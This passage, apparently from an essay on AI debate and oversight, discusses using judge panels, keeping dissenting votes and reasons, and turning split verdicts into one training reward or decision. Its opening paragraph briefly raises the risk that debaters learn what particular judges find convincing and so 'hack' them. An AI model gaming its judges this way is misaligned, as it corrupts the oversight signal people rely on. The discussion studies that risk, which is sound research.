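A test of this idea would need a fresh panel for the second vote. Shu's judges moved towards agreement just from being asked twice, so a rise in agreement among the original judges would prove little. Some debates should also get an extra round without the dissenters' reasons, to show whether the reasons themselves helped. In training, debaters might also use the reasons to learn what particular judges find convincing, which could make judge hacking easier.

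### One number and one outcome

A practical objection to treating disagreement as information is that the verdicts must eventually be reduced to a single result. A debater's reward in training has to be one number, not "three judges for and two against, for different reasons", and a company either releases a system or doesn't. On this view, a single judge gives the required answer directly, while a panel collects information that the developer must later discard.

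A developer can store the votes and reasons before turning them into a number. The developer can then use the same five votes to calculate a majority reward, an average, or an average with a penalty for disagreement, without asking anyone to judge again. If two judges turn out to be always wrong on the same cases, the developer can recalculate the old verdicts with different weights. Sasahara and colleagues similarly recommend recording how the votes split as well as whether the majority was right.

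The developer can also wait to choose an outcome until they know what the verdict is for. A 60–40 split may be good enough for choosing which of two drafts to improve, but too close for approving a medical treatment. Combining the votes before the purpose is known applies one standard to both decisions. In amplification, a stored split would let the judge who combines the sub-answers see which are doubtful, and perhaps ask about those again.

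The developer can attach the dissent to the decision, as courts do when they publish a minority opinion. *Reasoning Jury* lists dissenting views with its findings, although its accuracy tests don't take them into account. Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping a minority warning visible if it concerns a serious risk, even when the system presents one combined answer. Showing every split has a drawback, though, because in research they cite on second opinions, people relied on an AI more appropriately only if they didn't see too many disagreements about its correct answers. Explaining how often good judges disagree might reduce that problem, but Sasahara and colleagues have not yet tested this.

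The objection is harder to answer when the disagreement is about values and one AI system has to serve everyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy is the one with the highest average reward across different types of people. Finding that policy may require knowing which type of person gave each judgment, and the data often don't include this. Even with complete data, choosing to average is a value judgment, since a policy that 60% of people love and 40% hate can score as well as one that everybody finds acceptable.
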